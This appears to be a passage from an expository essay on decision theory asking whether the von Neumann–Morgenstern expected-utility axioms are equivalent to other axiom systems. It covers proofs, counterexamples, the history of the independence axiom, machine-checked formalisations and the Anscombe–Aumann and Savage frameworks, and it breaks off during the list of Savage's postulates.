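# Are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms equivalent to other axioms of coherent choice under uncertainty?

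## Preferences over lotteries and acts, and three senses in which axioms can be equivalent

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. An agent following the theory's rule gives every possible result of an option a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of that result, adds up the products, and prefers the option with the largest sum. On its own the rule looks arbitrary, because an agent could instead go by the worst case or give extra weight to certainty. Defenders of the rule therefore usually derive it from axioms, which are simpler conditions on the agent's preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known list of such axioms in 1944.

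Other lists of axioms lead to the same formula. In *Subjective Expected Utility*, Fishburn reviewed the theories that had appeared up to 1980 and named eleven authors or teams with their own theory. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched his axioms as early as 1926, nearly three decades before the statistician Leonard Savage published a different set, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) the two sets give "more or less the same result". Some theories start from something other than preferences. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) compared axioms for preferences with a theory about the uncertain gains and losses that an agent would accept, and called them "two seemingly different theories". Whether all these lists impose the same requirements on an agent, or different requirements that happen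 to lead to one formula, depends on what the agent has preferences about and on what "the same" means.

### Lotteries and acts

An outcome is a final result the agent cares about, described in as much detail as the agent's concerns require. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone chooses between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, and her choice depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. "A batch of wood" leaves out too much to count as an outcome for her, but "a warm house this winter" is closer.

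A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, with the probabilities given. Suppose the outcomes are holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. A ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is a lottery, and so is a certain trip to Bangkok, which gives Bangkok probability 1. Lotteries can be combined into mixtures. The mixture pX + (1−p)Z is the lottery that yields lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise. If X is the ticket, Z is Bangkok for certain and p is 1/2, the mixture gives Cardiff a chance of 3/8, Amsterdam 1/8 and Bangkok 1/2. Treating this two-stage ticket as the same thing as a one-stage ticket with the same final chances assumes that the agent is indifferent between them. Authors usually build this assumption into the set-up and do not list it as an axiom.

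In real choices, the probabilities are seldom given. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics for the region, but they don't determine the chance of a storm on this peak today, so she has to judge how far to trust them. Following the economist Frank Knight, decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are given and uncertainty when they are not.

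For uncertainty Savage used acts instead of lotteries. A state of the world is one way things might be in the respects that the agent neither knows nor controls, and an act is a function that assigns a result to each possible state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walk in doubtful weather:

| Act | If it stays dry | If it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | a delightful walk | a soaking |
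| Carry the umbrella | a pleasant walk | a pleasant walk |
| Get soaked whatever the weather | a soaking | a soaking |

The table contains no probabilities. Two people can face the same acts and disagree about the chance of rain, which cannot happen with a lottery because its chances are part of its description. Axioms for acts must therefore allow us to derive the agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences alone. They also require preferences over a great many acts. Savage's agent has preferences over every function from states to outcomes, so two states and three outcomes give nine acts. Some of these are odd, such as the act in the last row, which nobody could perform because it results in being soaked by rain even on a dry day.

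### Indifference and preferential gaps

Most axiom systems for preference take weak preference as the basic relation. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

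Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse, because an agent without a strict preference will still pick something when it has to. What separates them is the effect of a small improvement. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, with neither career seeming better than the other. Now make the legal career slightly better, say by a small rise in salary. If the person had been indifferent, the improved legal career would have to beat the clarinet. The proof needs only transitivity, the condition that whoever weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z:

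- The improved legal career is at least as good as the original one, which is at least as good as the clarinet, so the improved career is at least as good as the clarinet.
- If the clarinet were also at least as good as the improved career, then the original legal career, being at least as good as the clarinet, would be at least as good as its own improved version. It is not.

Raz thought it wrong to conclude that the modest improvement makes the law the better choice. If he is right about the person's preferences, they have a gap, and she was never indifferent. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it for preferences to the 1950s, citing a hint in Savage and a passage in which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce credited the idea to Howard Raiffa.

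Given transitivity, one improvement that fails to break the tie is enough to show a gap in a person's preferences. An improvement that does break the tie shows very little, because a large enough one would also break the tie for a person with a gap.

This argument depends on transitivity, which can fail when differences are too small to notice. Take 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and counts them as equally good, yet clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the last one. The drinker can therefore prefer one cup to another and still be indifferent between each of them and a third. If a slight improvement then leaves a tie unbroken, this reflects the drinker's inability to taste the difference, not a gap in preferences. Some philosophers also dispute Raz's conclusion about the careers.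 They hold that one career is better or the two are equally good, but that it is vague which, or that the person lacks the knowledge to tell. Chang holds instead that the careers stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls being "on a par".

If preferences are just choices, as the "revealed preference" tradition in economics holds, then an agent that must choose always reveals a weak preference, so it automatically satisfies completeness (of any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other). Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preference to be a judgement that explains choice. On that view, an agent can violate completeness, either because it has not thought the comparison through or because no amount of thought would settle it.

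### Ordinal and interval-scale utility

Nineteenth-century economists generally used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and explained preferences by it. Modern theory starts with preferences and treats a utility function as a set of numbers that records them. How much information about preferences the numbers contain depends on the scale.

An ordinal scale records only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9. Any relabelling that keeps the order records the same information, so averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless. For example, if one 50–50 gamble has prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another has prizes with 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, and the first gamble looks better. Relabelling the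 5 as 10 changes no ranking among the prizes, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale. The zero is arbitrary, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86. But differences compare the same way on both scales. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

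Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, saw that lotteries could put utility on a scale of this sort. Take an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and look for the chance of Cardiff at which it is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two. Say the chance is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the lottery is then

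1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4,

and since the agent is indifferent, Bangkok also gets 3/4. With different starting points, 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, the sum is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4, and Bangkok gets 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Changes of this form, multiplication by a positive constant and then the addition of any constant, leave every comparison of expected utilities as it was. Other changes do not. Squaring the first set of numbers gives 0, 9/16 and 1, which keeps the three cities in order, but the lottery now has an expected utility of 3/4 against 9/16 for Bangkok, and the agent's indifference has vanished from the record.

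The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, so utilities can't be compared between people. Two people can have the same three utilities even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad of three bad trips.

### What a representation theorem is

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) treats all measurement as matching structures. Measuring weight, for example, means showing that "is lighter than" among objects behaves like "is less than" among suitable numbers. A representation theorem proves that such a match exists. A uniqueness theorem shows how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers, which determines the kind of scale.

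The simplest theorem about preferences is that, for a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Given complete and transitive preferences, let the utility of an option be the number of options, itself included, to which the agent weakly prefers it. If the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, then Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3. Conversely, of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so preferences that match numbers must be complete and transitive too. An agent with even one preferential gap therefore has no ordinal utility function in this sense.

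In the expected-utility theorem for lotteries, the conditions on an agent's preferences hold if and only if there is a utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries as the agent does. The agent is then said to have an expected-utility representation. For acts, the theorem must establish that there are suitable probabilities as well as utilities. Neither kind of representation requires the agent to calculate anything, and what a representation shows about the agent is a separate question.

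The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as an "if and only if", but it states Savage's in only one direction: if preferences satisfy his axioms, the probabilities and utilities exist. Two sets of axioms that each suffice for the same formula need not be equivalent. For example, being a square suffices for having four right angles, and so does being a rectangle with unequal sides, but no figure is both.

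### Three senses of equivalence

Two lists of axioms are logically equivalent if every preference relation over a given set of options that satisfies one list also satisfies the other, and vice versa. For example, "all three sides are equal" and "all three angles are equal" are equivalent conditions on triangles in plane geometry. Two-way representation theorems make logical equivalence easy to prove. If each list holds if and only if the same kind of representation exists for the same options, the lists are equivalent.

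This sense does not apply when one list concerns lotteries and another concerns acts or gambles, because no relation can satisfy both. Such lists can instead be equivalent by translation, which requires a one-to-one correspondence between the relations that one list allows and the relations that the other allows. For example, a division of pupils into classes and the relation "is in the same class as" are different things under different rules, but each division determines exactly one such relation, and each such relation determines exactly one division.

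Philosophers of science use a similar idea, which Clark Glymour called definitional equivalence. As *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* (2014) explains, two theories in first-order logic are definitionally equivalent if each can be extended with definitions of the other's terms so that the two enlarged theories are logically equivalent. Glymour thought this condition was necessary for two theories to be equivalent but, as *Dualities in Physics* (2025) points out, not sufficient. Even a perfect translation between two theories may not settle whether they are about the same thing.

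A translation must also be natural to be informative. Suppes and Zinnes observed that any finite system of relations has a matching system of numbers, if one allows contrived relations between the numbers. Likewise, whenever two lists of axioms allow equally many preference relations, some one-to-one map links the two sets of relations. An informative map follows a rule that one can state, and it preserves the important operations, such as mixing.

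Equivalence by justification is looser than the other two senses. It means that violating one list of axioms leads to a failure that the other list forbids, given further assumptions about how the agent acts. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues in this way for axioms that entail expected utility theory. A money pump is a sequence of offers, known in advance, through which an agent's preferences lead it to a dominated strategy, which is a plan worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

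Whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are equivalent to some other list may have different answers for logical equivalence, translation and justification. Money-pump arguments concern justification. A money pump works only on an agent that trades as its preferences suggest, for instance one that will swap Y for X whenever it finds X at least as desirable. A critic can accept the arithmetic but deny that a sensible agent would trade like that. Also, showing that agents who violate an axiom can be exploited does not show that agents who satisfy it are safe, which needs a separate proof.

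## The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and why they yield expected utility

Suppose that an agent has preferences over all the lotteries on some finite set of outcomes. Write X ≽ Y if it weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y, X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y if it is indifferent. Most textbooks use four axioms, in a version close to one that N. E. Jensen published in 1967:

- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
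- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: for all X, Y and Z, and every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are numbers p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

The usual case for independence treats each mixture as a two-stage lottery. With probability 1−p both mixtures lead to Z, so the agent does equally well with either. Otherwise one leads to X and the other to Y, so the agent should rank the mixtures as it ranks X and Y. The axiom must exclude p = 0. At that value both mixtures are Z, which the agent weakly prefers to itself, so the axiom would require the agent to be indifferent between all lotteries. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, which sets out a full proof, includes p = 0 in its statement of the axiom, which must be a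 slip.

Continuity excludes outcomes so bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs an ordinary gain.

### The proof for finitely many outcomes

The proof compares every lottery with tickets that can only yield the best or the worst outcome. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite set of outcomes has a best member B and a worst member W, possibly tied with others. No lottery is better than B. If B ≽ X and B ≽ Y, then independence, applied twice, gives

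B = pB + (1−p)B ≽ pB + (1−p)Y ≽ pX + (1−p)Y,

and repeated mixing of this kind produces every lottery from the sure outcomes. By the same reasoning, no lottery is worse than W. If B ~ W, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, and a constant utility function represents it. From here on, suppose B ≻ W, and write M(p) for the lottery pB + (1−p)W.

A higher chance of the best outcome is always better, so M(p) ≻ M(q) whenever p > q. If q = 0, then M(q) is W. Since B ≻ W, independence implies that mixing B with W, with weight p on B, is better than mixing W with itself, so M(p) ≻ W. If q > 0, then M(q) is a mixture of M(p) and W, with weight q/p on M(p). Replacing W in that mixture with M(p) gives M(p), and by independence this is an improvement because M(p) ≻ W.

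Next we show that every lottery X ties with exactly one of the lotteries M(p). If X ~ B, then p is 1, and if X ~ W, then p is 0. Otherwise B ≻ X ≻ W. Call a number q low if X ≻ M(q) and high if M(q) ≻ X. Then 0 is low, 1 is high, and every low number is less than every high one. If q is low, then B ≻ X ≻ M(q), so by continuity some mixture of B and M(q) is still worse than X. That mixture is M(q′) for some q′ greater than q, so there is no largest low number. Similarly, there is no smallest high number.

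Now let p be the least number that no low number exceeds. It can't be low, because it would then be the largest low number. It can't be high, because there would then be a smaller high number that no low number exceeds. So the agent has no strict preference between X and M(p), and by completeness X ~ M(p). Without completeness, there could be a preferential gap between X and M(p) instead. No other number makes the agent indifferent, since M(p) gets strictly better as p rises.

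We define the utility u(X) as this matching probability. By transitivity, the agent ranks X and Y the same way it ranks M(u(X)) and M(u(Y)), so X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y).

It remains to show that the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes. Take a mixture rX + (1−r)Y. By independence, the agent stays indifferent if X gives way to M(u(X)), and then if Y gives way to M(u(Y)). The result contains only B and W, and its total chance of B is r·u(X) + (1−r)·u(Y). Hence

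u(rX + (1−r)Y) = r·u(X) + (1−r)·u(Y).

Applying this to the outcomes of a lottery one at a time gives the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility.

Conversely, suppose the agent ranks lotteries in the order of their expected utilities under some utility function. Completeness and transitivity hold because they hold for numbers. Independence holds because mixing X and Y with the same Z multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by the positive number p. Continuity holds because the expected utility of pX + (1−p)Z moves without jumps from that of Z to that of X as p goes from 0 to 1. The four axioms therefore hold if and only if the agent's preferences have an expected-utility representation.

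### Uniqueness and a worked example

Let v be any other function whose expected values rank the lotteries correctly. Each outcome x ties with M(u(x)), so v must give both the same expected value:

v(x) = u(x)·v(B) + (1−u(x))·v(W) = [v(B) − v(W)]·u(x) + v(W).

Since v(B) is greater than v(W), v is a positive affine transformation of u, which means that v equals u multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

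Take again the agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok to Amsterdam and is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Offer it these two tickets:

| | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ticket Y | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Y offers a better chance of the best holiday, Cardiff, but also a higher risk of the worst, Amsterdam. To compare X and Y, we can replace Bangkok in each with the lottery the agent values equally, a 0.75 chance of Cardiff and a 0.25 chance of Amsterdam. The 0.5 chance of Bangkok in X becomes a 0.375 chance of Cardiff and a 0.125 chance of Amsterdam, which brings X's total chance of Cardiff to 0.675. Y's total is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. The only other outcome is now Amsterdam, so the agent must prefer X. Expected utility gives the same ranking. With utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok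 and Cardiff, the expected utility is 3.7 for X and 3.6 for Y.

A different agent could just as consistently choose Y. If that agent were indifferent between Bangkok and a 0.6 chance of Cardiff, X would have an expected utility of 0.6 and Y 0.62. The two options tie when Bangkok's utility is 2/3, and above that the agent prefers X. For an agent who ranks the three cities in this order, the axioms leave only Bangkok's utility open, and that number determines how the agent ranks every lottery over the cities.

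### No axiom follows from the other three

For each axiom, there is a preference relation that violates it and satisfies the rest. Three of the four relations below use several utility functions. Since mixing with a common lottery never changes the sign of a difference in expected utility, any rule that depends only on these signs satisfies independence.

An agent can violate completeness by using two utility functions. It strictly prefers X to Y when both functions give X the higher expected utility, is indifferent when X and Y tie on both, and otherwise has a preferential gap. Suppose both functions assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, but one assigns 3/4 to Bangkok and the other 1/4. The functions then disagree about whether Bangkok is better than an even chance of the other two cities, so the agent has a preferential gap, which remains if the chance of Cardiff rises to 0.6. The agent's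 preferences are still transitive. They are also continuous, because mixing a small enough chance of a worse lottery into the preferred one cannot reverse either function's strict ranking.

The more familiar rule, "weakly prefer X when both functions rank it at least as high", would not work here because it also violates continuity. By that rule, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff is strictly better than Bangkok, since one function ranks them equally and the other ranks the gamble higher. With any extra risk of Amsterdam, the function that ranked them equally ranks Bangkok higher, so no mixture of the gamble with Amsterdam is better than Bangkok.

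A majority vote among three utility functions violates only transitivity. Let the agent weakly prefer X to Y when at least two of the functions rank X at least as high as Y. One of any two lotteries always gets at least two votes, so the relation is complete. A strict preference requires two functions that rank X strictly higher, which again secures continuity. But suppose the functions assign these numbers:

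| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Function 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Function 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Functions 1 and 3 rank Amsterdam above Bangkok, 1 and 2 rank Bangkok above Cardiff, and 2 and 3 rank Cardiff above Amsterdam, so the preferences form a cycle.

Continuity fails for an agent that ranks lotteries lexicographically, using one utility function and consulting a second only to break ties. For example, a traveller might care about safety first and about comfort only when safety is equal. She prefers a safe journey with coffee to a safe journey without it, and prefers either to dying on the way. Continuity requires that some lottery between the journey with coffee and death be better than the journey without coffee. But she ranks every such lottery lower, however small the chance of death, because it is less safe.

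Independence needs a rule of another type. Let the agent value a lottery over the three cities at

0.7 × (chance of Bangkok or Cardiff)² + 0.3 × (chance of Cardiff)².

Without the squares, this would be expected utility, with utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. With them, it is a rank-dependent rule, like those in some later rivals to expected utility theory. The relation is complete and transitive because each lottery gets a number, and continuous because the number changes smoothly with the chances. Bangkok gets 0.7 and a 0.8 chance of Cardiff gets 0.64, so the agent prefers Bangkok. Mixing each option half and half with Cardiff reverses this preference. The mixture with Bangkok gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775, while the other mixture, a 0.9 chance of Cardiff, gets 0.81.

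Someone who establishes three of the axioms must therefore still defend the fourth. For completeness, however, this depends on the formulation of continuity. Many authors use mixture-continuity, which requires that if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ Y holds for a sequence of values of p, it also holds at the limit, and likewise for Y ≽ pX + (1−p)Z. The agent that follows two utility functions only when both strictly agree violates this condition, because it prefers a chance p of Cardiff to Bangkok for every p above 3/4 but has a gap at exactly 3/4. The "at least as high" rule satisfies mixture-continuity but violates the Archimedean axiom.

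The Archimedean condition can be strengthened to require that X ≻ Y still hold when a small enough amount of any third lottery is mixed into either side. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) proves that, with this stronger form, the two conditions together imply completeness and full transitivity for any agent who has at least one strict preference and whose preferences satisfy weaker forms of transitivity. So an author who assumes both for mathematical convenience has ruled out preferential gaps without mentioning them.

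### How independence entered the list

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list of axioms does not include an independence axiom. According to *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995), this caused great confusion, because people could show that expected utility requires independence but could not find it among the axioms.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed independence implicitly through their choice of objects. Their "utilities" were in effect classes of lotteries, not numbers, and each class contained all the lotteries that are indifferent to one another. They assumed that these classes can be mixed with given probabilities, just as lotteries can. To mix two classes, one picks a lottery from each, mixes the two, and finds the class that contains the mixture. This works only if the resulting class doesn't depend on which lotteries are picked.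 So if X and X′ are in the same class, then pX + (1−p)Y and pX′ + (1−p)Y must also be in the same class as each other, which is independence for the case of indifference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing with the addition of masses. If we swap one of two objects for another of equal mass, their total mass stays the same. This is a well-established empirical fact, but Fishburn and Wakker point out that independence is not, since many experiments on risky choice have found people violating it.

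Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the independence axiom in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, both for indifference. Neither claimed it as new or cited a source, and Fishburn and Wakker infer that Marschak's colleagues already knew expected utility required it. Herman Rubin had used a two-way version for weak preference in a 1949 working paper. Also in 1949, Norman Dalkey explained how the original theory had presupposed independence, but few people noticed. Edmond Malinvaud published the first such explanation in 1952.

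Even then, the independence axiom's contribution was not obvious. The original list included the condition that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery ranks between the two, and in 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed that conditions of this type were enough for expected utility. Paul Samuelson, who had learned of independence from Marschak, convinced Savage in 1950 that they were not. Savage convinced Samuelson that independence was a reasonable requirement, and later adapted it to acts as the sure-thing principle. Several later writers wrongly credited Samuelson with inventing the axiom.

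The original axioms concern classes of equally preferred lotteries, and the textbook axioms concern the lotteries themselves, so the two lists are equivalent only by translation. Grouping equally preferred lotteries into classes translates the textbook list into the original one, and ranking lotteries by their classes translates it back. Marschak thought the original choice of objects unfortunate because agents compare lotteries, not classes of them.

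### Weaker axioms and mixture spaces

In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor found a list of axioms that is logically equivalent to the textbook one but has a much weaker independence axiom. Alongside completeness, transitivity and mixture-continuity, they required only that if X ~ Y, then ½X + ½Z ~ ½Y + ½Z. Mixing with Z again gives ¼X + ¾Z ~ ¼Y + ¾Z, and further steps extend the result to every fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Continuity extends it to the remaining proportions.

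Herstein and Milnor also did not need the options to be lotteries. Their theorem applies to any mixture space, which is a set with a mixing operation that obeys three rules:

- Mixing X and Y with weight 1 on X gives X.
- A mixture with weight p on X and 1−p on Y is the same as one with weight 1−p on Y and p on X.
- Mixing pX + (1−p)Y with Y again, with weight q on the first mixture, gives qpX + (1−qp)Y.

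Lotteries form a mixture space, and so do the points of a triangle. Functions that assign a lottery to each state of the world also form one, if they are mixed state by state. On any mixture space, preferences satisfy Herstein and Milnor's axioms if and only if some function U represents the preferences and is linear in mixing, meaning that U(pX + (1−p)Y) = p·U(X) + (1−p)·U(Y).

With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one. HET Website therefore fixes two lotteries, one strictly better than the other, and assigns them utilities of 1 and 0. The earlier argument then gives a utility to every lottery ranked between them. The same argument works on wider intervals, with utilities rescaled so that the two fixed lotteries keep their values. These utilities agree wherever the intervals overlap, and every lottery falls in some interval.

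A linear function is not always an expected utility, however. Suppose the lotteries include draws from a continuous range, such as a random number between 0 and 1, and let U(X) be the probability that X yields a result whose individual probability was zero. This U is linear, so the agent satisfies all four axioms. U assigns 0 to every sure outcome, so every expected utility would be 0, yet the agent strictly prefers the random draw, to which U assigns 1. This cannot happen when each lottery has finitely many possible results.

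Taking the weakest axiom from each list does not guarantee expected utility. Consider an agent choosing among lotteries over trips to Cardiff and Amsterdam. It is indifferent between all lotteries with a positive chance of Cardiff, and prefers each of them to a certain trip to Amsterdam. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom. They also trivially satisfy the textbook continuity axiom, which applies only to three lotteries in strict order, because this agent has only two ranks. But they have no expected-utility representation. An expected-utility agent that preferred Cardiff to Amsterdam would prefer a certain trip to Cardiff to a 1 per cent chance of one, and this agent is indifferent. The agent violates two-way independence, because it prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam but is indifferent once each is mixed half and half with Cardiff.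 It also violates mixture-continuity, because a chance p of Cardiff ties with a certain trip there for every p above 0 but not at 0.

So a list can combine a weak independence axiom with a strong continuity axiom, or the reverse. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) gives the exact conditions for an independence axiom that runs only from X ≽ Y to the mixtures. Together with completeness and transitivity, this axiom suffices for a linear representation if one adds any one of three continuity conditions: mixture-continuity, the Archimedean condition, or a condition derived from the work of Herman Wold. The Archimedean condition must have the stronger form here, because otherwise the agent with two ranks would satisfy the axioms. The third condition requires, roughly, that if a lottery is ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two ties with it.

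The trade-off between independence and continuity holds even without completeness. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) proves that, for any reflexive and transitive preferences, one-way independence combined with a strong continuity condition is equivalent to a stronger independence axiom combined with a weaker continuity condition.

### Machine-checked proofs

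Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, verified the theorem in both directions for finitely many outcomes. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Their continuity axiom requires that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, some mixture of X and Z, possibly X or Z itself, ranks equal to Y.

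Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses another proof assistant, Lean 4, to prove that the utility function exists and is unique up to a positive affine transformation, also for finitely many outcomes. Li splits independence into one axiom for strict preference and one for indifference, and shows that, given the other axioms, these two imply the usual if-and-only-if version.

But Li's continuity axiom, as printed, is too strong. Whenever X ≽ Y ≽ Z and X ≻ Z, it requires some mixture of X and Z to be strictly better than Y and another to be strictly worse, even when Y ties with X. If Y is X itself, some mixture of X and Z must be strictly better than X, but independence makes every such mixture strictly worse, as Li also proves. So no agent with a strict preference can satisfy the printed axioms. The existence theorem is still true, but it applies only to agents that are indifferent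 between all lotteries. The paper's routine for computing utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, which is correct only for such agents.

Lean accepted the proof because a proof assistant checks what follows from the axioms, not whether they are the intended ones. A simple fix is to apply the axiom only when X ≻ Y ≻ Z and treat ties with X or Z separately. Parsert and Kaliszyk's version doesn't have this problem because it allows a mixture with all its weight on X, which ties with Y when Y is X.

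## When probabilities are not given: the axioms of Anscombe and Aumann, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given. In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann published a theory that derives them from preferences by adding states of the world to lotteries. Savage had already derived probabilities from preferences without using lotteries in 1954. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker did so without either lotteries or the division into states, acts and outcomes.

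### Anscombe and Aumann: acts with lotteries as results

Anscombe and Aumann imagined a roulette wheel, whose chances are known, and a horse race, whose chances are a matter of opinion. Each possible winner of the race is a state. An act assigns a lottery to each state, and the wheel settles the winner's lottery after the race. To mix two acts f and g, we mix their lotteries state by state. If horse 1 wins, for example, ½f + ½g yields an even mixture of the lotteries that f and g assign to that state.

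Acts mixed in this way form a mixture space. By Herstein and Milnor's theorem, preferences over acts that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms therefore have a representation U that is linear in mixing. To see what U looks like, take n states and fix any act h. For each state s, let f_s be the act that agrees with f in state s and with h everywhere else. Then

(1/n)f + ((n−1)/n)h = (1/n)f₁ + … + (1/n)fₙ,

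because in each state exactly one of the acts on the right yields f's lottery and the others yield h's. Since U is linear,

U(f) = U(f₁) + … + U(fₙ) − (n−1)U(h).

So the value of an act is a constant plus a sum with one term per state. U_s(X) denotes the term for state s when the act yields lottery X in that state. Each U_s is also linear, so it is an expected utility, with a utility function that may differ from state to state.

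Nothing so far makes these functions agree with one another. Consider an agent with the following values for two gifts:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 3 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 2 |

The agent adds up the values for the two states, and averages them when the gift depends on the wheel. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms, but we cannot infer from them how likely it thinks rain is. If the probability of rain is 1/2, the umbrella has utility 6 when it rains and the ice cream has utility 4 when it is dry. If the probability is 3/4, those utilities are 4 and 8, and every act has the same value as before.

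Anscombe and Aumann's extra axiom is monotonicity: if the agent weakly prefers f's lottery to g's in every state, it weakly prefers f to g. Preferring one lottery to another here means preferring to receive it whatever the state. The agent with the gifts violates this axiom. It prefers an umbrella whatever the weather (3) to an ice cream whatever the weather (2), but its favourite act is to receive the umbrella if it rains and the ice cream if it stays dry (5).

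Monotonicity makes all the U_s copies of one utility function. Let B and W be the best and worst outcomes, with B strictly better. Scale U so that receiving B in every state has value 1 and receiving W in every state has value 0, and let u(X) be the value of receiving X in every state. The agent is then indifferent between X and a lottery with chance u(X) of B and otherwise W. By monotonicity, applied in both directions, replacing X with that lottery in state s alone makes no difference either. Hence

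U_s(X) = u(X)·U_s(B) + (1−u(X))·U_s(W) = U_s(W) + p_s·u(X),

where p_s = U_s(B) − U_s(W). These numbers are not negative, by monotonicity again, and they add up to 1 because of the way we scaled U. They are the agent's probabilities, and the value of an act is the sum over states of p_s·u(f(s)). If an agent is indifferent between "Cardiff if it rains, Amsterdam if not" and a 0.4 chance of Cardiff on the wheel, its probability for rain is 0.4.

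Wakker and Zank (1999), in *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility*, state the theorem for finitely many states, with a strict form of monotonicity that excludes impossible states. The axioms then hold if and only if there is an expected-utility representation that gives every state a positive probability. They also reverse the usual order of proof by deriving the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, on which Anscombe and Aumann relied, from the two-state case of Anscombe and Aumann's theorem. To do this, they treat a pair of lotteries X₁ and X₂ as an act and rank it as the agent ranks ½X₁ + ½X₂.

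This doesn't make the two sets of requirements equivalent. The axioms have the same names, but Anscombe and Aumann apply independence to acts, including acts that depend on the race. An agent can satisfy independence for every roulette lottery and violate it for bets on horses. The state-by-state mixing also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether randomisation comes before or after the race. The 1963 article made this assumption and allowed randomisation at both points. As Wakker and Zank note, the modern version has no randomisation before the race.

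### Savage's postulates

Savage's acts yield plain outcomes, with no wheel. In his terminology an event is a set of states, and an event is null if changing an act's results there never affects the agent's preferences. His postulates, in words, are:

- P1: preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same results outside some event, replacing those shared results with other shared results leaves the ranking of the acts unchanged.
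- P3: the agent prefers one outcome to another for certain if and only if it prefers to have the first rather than the second on any non-null event, other results being equal.
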